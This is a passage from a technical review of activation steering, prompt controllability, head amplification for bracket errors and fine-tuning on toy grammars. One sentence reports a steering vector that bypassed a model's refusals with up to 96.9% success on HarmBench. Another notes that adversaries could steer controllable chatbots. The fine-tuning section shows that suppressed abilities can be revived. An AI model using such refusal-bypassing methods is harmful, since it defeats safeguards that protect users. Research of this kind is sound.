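Hindupur and colleagues next trained a two-layer, 128-dimensional model on Menon and colleagues' English grammar, then trained autoencoders with 256 features on the model's middle residual stream. The parts of speech formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions, so top-k needed a different k to reconstruct each one well. SpaDE's best features reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The comparison favoured the older designs, because Hindupur and colleagues reported those designs' best results from a sweep but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters.

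However, the task also suits SpaDE because each word in this grammar belongs to one part of speech, so the labels never overlap and a feature can identify them from the current word alone. Identifying whether a noun is a subject or an object would be harder because that depends on context. Hindupur and colleagues also suggest that mismatched geometry may explain why Menon's features had no causal effect, but they measured only how well features matched concepts and did not steer with them.

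### Did the warning hold in full-size models?

It held in a weaker form. Features that track a concept well often steer poorly, but many features in large models do change the output, and choosing features by that effect improves steering.

The closest parallel is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared steering methods on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. SAE features averaged 0.165, compared with 0.239 for a difference of averages, 0.615 for LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) and 0.894 for prompting. Wu and colleagues then used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (0.5 is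 chance), but the steering score fell to 0.157.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the problem is how researchers choose features. They distinguish input features, which are active on certain words, from output features, which make certain words more likely. Few features are strongly both. For example, one feature was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". To find output features, they amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became. The table shows steering scores at two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model.

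| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, strongest output features only (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the original scores. Their own unfiltered scores are the fairer baseline, and filtering raised those by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the averages for prompting and LoRA include every concept.

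Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and found that interpretability only weakly predicted how well they steered (rank correlation 0.30). Selecting features that strongly changed the model's confidence about the next word more than doubled average steering scores, but more interpretable autoencoders did not gain more from this selection (correlation −0.07). Part of the gain may be selection bias, because the method tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best.

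The best evidence against the warning from toy languages comes from Jørgensen and Hansen. They matched features to topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering scored about the same as LoRA did in *AXBENCH*, though still below prompting. Removing the filter that checked features for their effect on output made little difference, so features chosen purely by correlation could steer well. However, the tags were popular topics such as baseball, which may be easier to steer towards than the concepts in *AXBENCH*, since prompting also scored higher on them.

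Results on narrower tasks are also more favourable. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered with a single feature related to reasoning. This worked better than steering with a difference of average activations on mathematics benchmarks, and equally well on instruction following. Steering at constant strength often made the model repeat single words, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features by correlation and reports fewer side effects than fine-tuning at similar accuracy.

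## How far an added vector or a prompt can move the output

An attempt to steer a model can fail because someone chose the wrong input or because no allowed input would have worked. Control theory, which engineers use to design autopilots, has terms for distinguishing these cases. The *reachable set* from a starting state contains every output that some allowed input can produce. A system is *controllable* on a set of targets if it can reach every target from every starting state.

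For a language model, the starting state is the text already in the context, and the input may be a prompt or a vector added to the activations. How far the output can move depends heavily on which inputs are allowed. Suppose a perfect Dyck-2 model has to continue `([`. A valid prompt placed before `([` can never make `)` a legal next symbol, because the last open bracket is still `[`. Adding `]` after `([` makes `)` legal. An invalid prompt placed before `([`, such as `)`, might also make the model output `)`, because no training string started that way.

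### Meaningful sentences or any string of tokens

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, limit their analysis to "meaningful" sentences, which they define as anything one could assemble from segments of Internet text. Their reachable set contains the complete sentences a model can generate from a given first token. Because the model samples at random, almost any string has a tiny chance of appearing, so reachability alone is a weak condition. They therefore call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting token leads to it with probability close to 1. For chatbots they add a stricter version, in which the user must be able to bring the last few tokens to any desired values from any context.

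They conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable, so an adversary could steer them, although designers could add safeguards that keep a model away from unwanted states. The argument needs strong assumptions. Their sufficient condition requires that, with the rest of the context fixed, each possible next token results from exactly one choice of a particular context token. Real models probably violate this, because many different words in the same position leave the most likely next word unchanged.

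In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) allow every token sequence, including gibberish, both as a prompt and as a target. They assume greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely next token, and they exclude the trivial solution of typing the target into the output. Under their definition, a model is controllable only if it can reach every token sequence from every starting text.

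Prompts of limited length cannot make a model produce every possible string, because under greedy decoding each prompt gives only one output. With four bracket symbols, there are 64 prompts of length three but 1,024 strings of length five, so at least 960 of those strings are out of reach. Bhargava and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, under which a model is k-ε controllable on a dataset if prompts of at most k tokens can reach the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases.

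### Searching for prompts

Bhargava and colleagues placed prompts before short passages from Wikipedia and tried to make a language model output one chosen next token. They used search algorithms to find prompts of up to ten tokens. The table gives the results for Falcon-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Target | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | 89% |
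| A token drawn at random from the model's whole ranking | 46% |

These are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Tokens with a low initial probability also didn't always need long prompts, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. If bracket models behave similarly, a near-zero probability for an illegal symbol on ordinary strings is weak evidence that no prompt can produce it.

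To prove that a target is unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues derive a bound for a single attention layer. The layer averages value vectors from both the prompt and the given text. The part from the given text may point partly away from the target, and the prompt then has to cancel that component. Let r be the component's length when the layer reads the given text alone. The target is unreachable with k prompt tokens if

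r > kγ,

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the given text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. For example, if r = 1 and γ = 0.3, no prompt of three tokens can reach the target, because kγ is only 0.9. With four tokens kγ is 1.2, so the theorem no longer rules the target out, but it doesn't guarantee that a suitable prompt exists either. The bound also covers only one layer, so it can't settle what a complete transformer can reach.

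### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a control process. The opening message is the starting state, the user's later messages are the inputs, and a program or classifier turns each reply into a measurement, such as its length in characters. The reachable set contains the measurements the user can obtain after a given number of turns.

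They estimate this set by drawing random requests from a template, running the conversations and recording the results. They disregard any value that occurs with probability below a small threshold p. A value with probability p or more is missing from all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N possible values, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the number of samples must satisfy

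m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and it must also be at least N. For ten possible string lengths and p = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. For 100 possible values, 149 are enough. The bound requires no knowledge of how the model works. It is also somewhat cautious: in a test with Google's Gemma3-4B where the formula required 104 samples, about 40 would have been enough.

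Controllability depends on many starting states, so the researchers repeat this procedure for k random opening messages. Their *α-controllable set* contains the values that the user can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starts. They set α = 0.1 and use

k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε is the tolerated error in the set and δ_C is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.04, this requires 59 starts. Every one of the 59 reachable sets has to be right, so keeping the overall confidence at 95% takes 214 conversations per start for the ten string lengths. That makes about 12,600 conversations in total.

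Cheng and colleagues' estimation procedure is stricter than their definition of the α-controllable set, because it keeps only the values found from every sampled start. A value that the user can reach from 95% of starts belongs to the set, but the chance of finding it from all 59 sampled starts is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. They state that their estimate always contains the true α-controllable set, which this example contradicts. When they report that a model is not fully controllable, a few unusual opening messages may be responsible.

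### Results on even numbers, string lengths and word lengths

For several of the tasks, a program can check exactly whether the output meets the target. Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models for an even or odd number, a string of 1 to 10 characters, or a sentence with a given average word length from 2 to 10 letters. They also asked for text with a given level of formality, which a neural network scored. Each request came with five examples, and the user gave feedback for up to five turns. The table shows how much of the target range was in the estimated controllable set.

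| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number | Not all | All | Not all |
| String length | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Formality | Not all | All | All |

No model was fully controllable on all four tasks, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen3-4B controlled formality and parity perfectly but often answered the word-length request with stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

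Some of these failures are less serious than they look. SmolLM3-3B usually gave a number of the requested kind, yet the procedure classed it as not controllable, which could happen if it failed from only a few starts. The word-length prompt also wrongly gave "Stop redistribution!" as an example with an average of exactly 10 letters per word. The words have 4 and 14 letters, so the average is 9. This mistake may have contributed to the models doing worst on long words.

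Controllability generally increased with size in tests of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The results are therefore a poor guide to today's much larger models.

A model can be fully controllable and still not do what the user asks. For example, a model that always gives an odd number when asked for an even one, and an even number when asked for an odd one, is fully controllable because it can reach both targets. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in two image generation models. The models covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the saturation they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with the saturation requested. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how closely outputs match requests.

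The results apply only to the chosen kind of request. A model that fails to produce a nine-character string on request might still copy one from the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues count a target as reachable if a search finds even one prompt that works, while Cheng and colleagues disregard outputs produced by fewer than 5% of their random requests. The low figures from Cheng and colleagues therefore don't conflict with the high ones for single tokens.

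### Vectors that reproduce an exact sentence

An added vector can also serve as the control input. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 and 2022 that searched for a vector to make a model generate one chosen sentence. The search adjusts the vector step by step to raise the sentence's log-probability and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

In 2019, Subramani and colleagues added the vector to the hidden state of LSTMs at every step. With the largest of their three models, they recovered at least 99% of the tokens. In 2022, they tested a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on 256 text sequences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. The table shows how well the output matched the target, measured in BLEU. BLEU scores overlapping word sequences, and 100 is a perfect match.

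| Where they added the vector | At every position | At the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, attention | 100 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, feedforward | 100 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100 | 91.7 |
| Output map | 6.7 | – |

Adding a single vector in a middle layer was nearly enough to determine the whole text. Adding one at the output map worked poorly, probably because it raises the scores of the same tokens at every position and so can't control word order.

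The LSTM experiments also included sequences of random tokens, and the vectors reproduced these almost perfectly up to a length of 28. Each token came from a vocabulary of 20,234, so it carries about 14.3 bits of information, and 28 of them carry about 400 bits. The model's knowledge of English doesn't help predict a random sequence, so the vector must supply nearly all of that information. Finding a vector that reproduces a sentence therefore shows that the vector has enough capacity to store the sentence, but not that its direction corresponds to any concept in the model.

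### Finding a reusable vector is harder

In these experiments, each sentence had its own vector. A reusable vector has to work across many inputs, including ones outside the set used to find it. For example, a vector that makes a bracket model print `([])` from an empty context could have any effect after `{`. A useful vector for deeper nesting would have to increase the depth after many different prefixes while keeping the strings valid. Searching for a vector that produces an exact sentence also requires the full sentence in advance, so it can't help find a new string with a certain property.

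Averaging vectors for single sentences can produce a more general one. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers found vectors for positive and negative reviews, averaged each group and took the difference. Adding this difference at strength 1.5 changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty", while strengths of 0.5 and 1 left the sentence unchanged. Subtracting it changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is bitter and bitter", which reversed the sentiment but made the sentence awkwardly repetitive.

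A vector fitted to one example can sometimes work on others without averaging. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a vector that bypassed a model's refusals with a success rate of up to 96.9% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

### A toy classifier with adjustable difficulty

Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, studied when a fixed vector is enough. Their task is not a formal language. It is an artificial classification problem in which each input has several labels, with no strings and no grammar. It does have exact targets, however, and the researchers can vary its difficulty in three ways:

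- how densely the features are packed, roughly the number of features divided by the number of dimensions
- how many attributes they steer at once
- how many values the steered attribute can take

One study compared fixed vectors with more flexible edits that use projections. Fixed vectors did worse as the task became more complex in any of the ways tested, while the flexible edits did worse only when there was too little training data. With little data, fixed vectors usually did better than the flexible edits, regardless of complexity.

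Dense features cause trouble partly because their directions can overlap, so adding a vector along one also changes the reading along another. For example, the unit directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866) have a cosine of 0.5. Adding 2a raises the reading along a by 2, but it also raises the reading along b by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Adding (2, −1.155) instead raises the reading along a by 2 and leaves the reading along b unchanged.

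This correction can disturb a third feature in the same plane. If that feature's direction is c = (−0.5, 0.866), the corrected vector lowers the reading along c by 2. In two dimensions, fixing two of the readings determines the third. A vector that steers several attributes at once has to meet more such conditions, so it reaches this limit sooner. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes similar interference between attributes in language models. Its method trains a non-linear classifier on the activations and follows the classifier's gradient, so the direction of the edit can change with the input.

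The number of values an attribute can take affects whether adding a fixed vector is enough to control it. Suppose an attribute has three values, which the model stores as 0, 1 and 2 along a unit direction w. Setting every input to the middle value requires adding 1 to some inputs, subtracting 1 from others and leaving the rest alone, so no fixed vector works. A projection works because it removes each input's component along w before adding cw, where c is the desired value. With w = (1, 0) and c = 1, both (0, 3) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). For an attribute with only two values, the projection matters less because a large enough fixed shift can push every input past the boundary between them.

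Flexible edits need more data because they have more parameters to learn. In 64 dimensions, a fixed vector has 64 parameters, while a full matrix plus a vector has 4,160. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* describes a compromise in which the added vector is a low-rank linear function of the current activation. In a toy classifier, this worked better than fixed vectors when the activation space was cramped or the required change was complex, but it needed more data on easy tasks. Layer normalisation helped both methods.

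Neither toy study tested a language model or continuous features, so they can't show how often these problems arise in practice. There is some evidence that the geometry matters in language models too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering is unreliable when the target behaviour has no coherent direction.

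### Steering along a curve

Projections assume that a concept lies along straight directions. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) suggests that some steering failures arise because models store certain concepts non-linearly, and it recommends methods that allow for this.

Language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day, while a path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

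In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and replaced the model's activation with successive points along either the curve or a straight line. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

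Along the curve, the model's answer moved through neighbouring values in order. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The researchers added up how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces. On weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. On ages, it was 5.21 for the curve and 13.49 for the line. Across the four tasks, the curve reduced the total by an average factor of 2.8.

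Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, because the curve passes through average activations that already correspond to normal answers, and its outputs are likely to look normal there. Both paths also have the same endpoints, so they give the same final answer, and the choice between them matters mainly for intermediate settings.

A second experiment is less open to this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path through the model's normal output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the fitted curve much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42). The match was looser for ages (0.47 versus 0.24).

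Their closest task to a formal language used a five-by-five grid with an arbitrary word at each point. The prompt listed the words visited on a random walk, and the model had to predict a neighbouring word. The legal walks form a regular language, because an automaton with one state per grid point, plus a reject state, can check them. They fitted a curved surface with two coordinates to the activations. Moving along one coordinate shifted the model's predictions in the corresponding grid direction and hardly changed them in the other, while straight-line steering again caused jumps. Since the grid determines which words may come next, a program could also check whether each edit moves the probability to the neighbours of the intended point.

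## Correcting bracket errors in pretrained code models

Language models trained on ordinary text and code also have to balance brackets, and some get very short lines wrong. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Failure by Interference*, using seven pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Even models that always gave the wrong answer had attention heads that favoured the right one, and amplifying such heads corrected nearly all the errors.

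### Four versions of one line of Python

Each prompt has a comment, such as `#print the string 454`, followed by an unfinished line of code. The models' tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the model has to pick the right token in a single step.

| Sub-task | Unfinished line | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| One | `print(454` | `)` |
| Two | `print(str(454` | `))` |
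| Three | `print(str(str(454` | `)))` |
| Four | `print(str(str(str(454` | `))))` |

For each sub-task, Rai and colleagues made 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts by inserting random numbers from 100 to 999. They used the training prompts only to rank parts of the model and never changed its weights.

The test counts some completions as errors even though they balance the brackets, such as printing `)` and then `))` on the third line. The comment is there because more digits could otherwise follow the number. An earlier study by the same group, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), found that such a comment was needed to make the correct answer unambiguous.

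### Scoring a component by the tokens it promotes

Every attention head and feedforward neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. The logit lens multiplies that vector by the model's output map to show how much the head or neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score.

Suppose a head adds h = (2, 1) when the correct token is `)))`, and the output map has these columns:

| Token | Column | Score from this head |
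|---|---|---|
| `)` | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| `))` | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| `)))` | (1.5, 1) | 4 |
| `))))` | (1, 1) | 3 |

The head counts as correct on this prompt because `)))` has the highest score of the four. By a second measure, the head promotes every token that scores at least half as much as its top token in the whole vocabulary. If its top token is a comma with a score of 5, the threshold is 2.5, so the head promotes `))` and `))))` as well as `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion.

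They summarise promotion with recall and precision. Recall is how often the component promotes a token when the prompt needs it, and precision is how often its promotions of that token are correct. Half of the prompts in each calculation need the token, so a head that promotes `)))` on every prompt has 100% recall and 50% precision without counting anything.

High accuracy on a single sub-task is weak evidence for the same reason. Miller and colleagues found a head in CodeLlama-7b that always promotes exactly two closing parentheses. A head like this can be perfect on the two-parenthesis prompts and useless on the others.

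### Few components work on more than one sub-task

Rai and colleagues call a component reliable if it is at least 70% accurate on more than one sub-task. Across the seven models, only 24 of 5,520 attention heads met this standard, and another 145 reached 70% on just one sub-task. Seventeen of about 550,000 neurons also met it.

Each neuron can be right on at most two sub-tasks, because it always adds the same vector, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. A negative coefficient reverses the neuron's ranking of the four tokens, but no coefficient can move a middle token to the top. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama-7b has an average coefficient of −1.04 on one-parenthesis prompts, where it promotes `)`, and 1.29 on four-parenthesis prompts, where it promotes `))))` but also `)))`.

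In CodeLlama-7b, attention head L30H0 (layer 30, head 0) was almost 100% accurate on all four sub-tasks, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model. The comparison favours the head, because the head is scored on only four tokens while the model has to choose from its full vocabulary. L30H0 attends mainly to a function name whose parenthesis is still open, which resembles the top-of-stack attention in small bracket models.

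Most components had low precision and low recall. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models make errors when many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. For example, suppose the correct token is `)))`, and one reliable head raises its score relative to `))` by 2 points, while ten unreliable heads each lower it by 0.3. The wrong token then scores 1 point higher. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.6 increases its contribution to 3.2 points, which exceeds the unreliable heads' total of 3, so the correct token scores higher.

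### Ranking and amplifying heads

Their method, RASteer, works as follows:

1. Group the components by the number of sub-tasks on which they are at least 70% accurate, with the highest number first.
2. Within each group, rank them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the sub-tasks.
3. Select the top k components.
4. Multiply their outputs by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen for each model on the development prompts.

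The method amplifies the same heads at every position and for every sub-task, so it doesn't require knowing in advance how many parentheses are missing. All the models already scored 99% or 100% on the first two sub-tasks. The table shows the other two, with up to 60 amplified heads.

| Model | Three: before | Three: after | Four: before | Four: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | about 100% | 0% | little gain |
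| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | about 100% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | about 100% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | about 100% | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | about 100% | 1% | about 100% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | about 100% | 87% | about 100% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | about 100% | 83% | about 100% |

Larger models usually needed fewer heads. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, while amplifying sixty neurons had no effect.

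Rai and colleagues could not explain the failure in GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate on four parentheses, and their top heads have similar F1 scores. The paper's account of reliable and unreliable components therefore doesn't predict when amplification will work.

### Does the choice of heads matter?

For comparison, Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by their effect in activation patching. Amplifying the top heads from this ranking worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. The comparison was uneven because patching requires prompts that the model gets right, and the GPT-2 models got no four-parenthesis prompts right. This can't fully explain the smaller models' results, though, since GPT-2 XL also got none right and still improved.

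In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. Larger models may therefore have many sets of heads that work. Rai and colleagues don't compare the heads their ranking selects with randomly chosen ones, so it is unclear how much the ranking helps in these models.

Steering the wrong attention heads can make a model's output much worse. Amplifying five more heads in GPT-2 Medium, at earlier positions that affect the answer only indirectly, reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also selects heads by their direct effect on the output, to resolve conflicts between instructions. Steering all the heads instead brought only marginal gains in accuracy and made degenerate, repetitive output 14 times as common.

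### Effects on other code

Rai and colleagues checked for side effects by amplifying the top 20 heads in three models and running HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

Steering up to 60 heads lowered the HumanEval scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b by 1 to 1.5 points. The GPT-2 models, which gained the most from steering, solve no HumanEval problems, so the benchmark can't show whether steering damaged them.

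A single benchmark is also limited evidence that other abilities are intact. Raj (2026) found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that added vectors chosen to preserve certain benchmark scores could still degrade abilities those benchmarks did not cover.

### Arithmetic

Rai and colleagues also tested RASteer on problems with two numbers from 0 to 500 and an answer in the same range. They used 750 training, 350 development and 350 test problems, and amplified the 30 heads with the highest recall.

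| Operation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% → 0% | 25.41% → 31.66% | 82.33% → 84.33% |
| Subtraction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2.50% | 87.91% → 88.00% |
| Multiplication | 17.50% → 17.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 74.08% → 80.08% |
| Division | 19.66% → 23.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

The largest gain was 20.25 percentage points, for multiplication in Pythia-6.9b. Unlike in the bracket task, accuracy hardly rose where it started at zero. A model that scores zero may still have a usable skill, as GPT-2 XL did for brackets, or it may have little to amplify.

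### Amplifying a skill or adding a behaviour

If a head adds h(x) to the residual stream on input x, multiplying its output by α adds an extra (α − 1)h(x). This extra vector changes with the input, so the same α can push L30H0's answer towards `))` after two open parentheses and towards `)))` after three. Rai and colleagues did not use a fixed steering vector for this task because it would favour the same tokens every time.

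The drawback is that scaling can only use what the head already computes. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, describe scaling as strengthening, weakening or reversing directions already in the model. Adding a vector can introduce a direction the model would not have produced on that input. In their experiments on two synthetic tasks, learned multipliers worked about as well as learned vectors and used far fewer parameters.

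Steering with added vectors may also depend on what the model already knows. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This reduced false answers by up to 22% on questions the model could answer correctly when asked directly, but by less than 8% on questions it consistently got wrong.

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, scaled task-related neurons in GPT-2 models. The correct token's probability rose by a relative 28% on average when it started below 0.07, but by less than 8% when it started above 0.10. The arithmetic tasks started at 0.026 or less, so even a 70% gain, the largest in the main GPT-2 experiments, would raise the probability to at most 0.044. A preliminary test on Pythia-160M gave a larger average gain on arithmetic, 179%. Amplifying the arithmetic neurons also reduced poetry fluency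 by 8 to 12 points.

A signal that an answer is wrong also doesn't necessarily identify the right one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles by trial and error. Probes predicted well whether the model would succeed, but steering along the probes' directions did not consistently improve its answers. This is probably because a signal that an attempt can still succeed doesn't specify the next calculation, whereas L30H0's output already favours the correct token.

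### Templates and additive contributions

Rai and colleagues warn that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well RASteer works. Within each sub-task, the prompts differ only in the number. No parenthesis has closed yet, so a model could find the answer by counting the function names, without matching any brackets.

Miller and colleagues used more varied prompts, with different functions, up to 12 opening parentheses, and some parentheses already closed. L30H0 still promoted the correct number, which suggests that it does more than recognise one template. But CodeLlama-7b was only 76.2% accurate when three parentheses were missing, and all its failures came on lines with nine to eleven opening parentheses. RASteer's results don't show whether amplification would help with these lines.

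Stoehr and colleagues found that their multipliers transferred poorly to a differently worded prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect, effectiveness fell from −1.57 on new prompts with the original wording to −2.66 with the different wording. But their multipliers are tied to particular positions, so changing the wording affects them more directly than it would RASteer.

Rai and colleagues also assume that the final scores are a sum of separate contributions, which could miss components that suppress noise. The collapse in GPT-2 Medium shows this assumption is incomplete, because the added heads could affect the answer only through later computation. RASteer's heads also feed into later layers, so its success doesn't prove that the direct contributions alone cause the improvement.

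### Bracket errors in newer models

The seven models date from 2019 to 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. Later studies test brackets or code in newer models, but none repeats the RASteer experiment.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters could judge if strings of up to 500 brackets nested correctly. The models' chance of answering correctly fell roughly exponentially with length, though more slowly in larger models. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on bracket strings of at most 40 symbols. The model was accurate at similar lengths, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% on differently structured strings of 20,480 symbols.

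Evidence from everyday programming is less precise. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) lists missing curly braces among the errors that stopped generated code from compiling. But a programmer in the forum thread *#_ as a semantic block-closing marker for LLM-friendly Clojure* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never struggles with parentheses in Clojure, which uses them heavily, and can fix its own mistakes.

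Outside tools can also correct these errors without knowledge of the model's internals. A decoder that enforces the grammar can guarantee balanced output, and *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that giving models access to a compiler reduced syntax errors by about 75%.

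## Fine-tuning on grammars: what is suppressed, kept and learned

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could remove an ability that an activation edit only hides. In experiments on grammars, such abilities usually last a long time. A fine-tuned model soon stops producing whatever its new training data leaves out, but it keeps the internal representations that made those outputs possible. Fine-tuning can also teach a model procedures it had almost never used, mostly by combining steps it could already perform.

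### Counting b's by counting a's

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, took models that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. They built one model, which counted a's, with Tracr, a tool that compiles programs directly into transformer weights. They trained others, with about 3 million parameters, on strings of a's, b's and c's from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). Each string came with tokens that specified a task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. The letter b appeared in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of these instructions.

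They then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding 1. For a string with 12 a's, this shortcut gives 13, which is correct if the string has 13 b's but wrong if it has 9.

Models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning tended to learn the shortcut, and they did well only on strings where it worked. Models that had counted b's more often learned to count them properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings. Jain and colleagues use the term *wrapper* for a small addition to an existing ability, such as "add 1".

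Several tests suggest that the ability to count a's was still there. Linear probes could usually read the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' activations. The exception was in models that had rarely counted b's and that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates. (The learning rate sets the size of each weight update.)

They also estimated how much deleting each neuron would improve the counting of a's, then deleted the neurons with the highest estimates. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the accuracy on a's and reduced accuracy on b's. Deleting so few neurons is unlikely to create a counting ability, so the ability must have survived fine-tuning. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%, provided the fine-tuning strings had followed the one-more-b pattern.

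### Bringing the old ability back

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models with enough earlier training on counting b's regained the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 training steps, and the others took about 3,000. A comparison model originally trained to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

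Some models were trained to give the wrong answer by reporting the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning still restored the correct answer faster than training a comparison model.

In another experiment, three task tokens all meant "count". Fine-tuning used only one of them, and afterwards the model could no longer count a's when given that token. With either of the other two, it still counted a's perfectly if b had been common enough in pretraining. Fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to one token without removing its ability to count a's.

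The abilities did not survive every kind of fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues could revive the compiled model's ability to count a's after fine-tuning it at a learning rate of 0.01, but not at 0.1, the highest rate they used.

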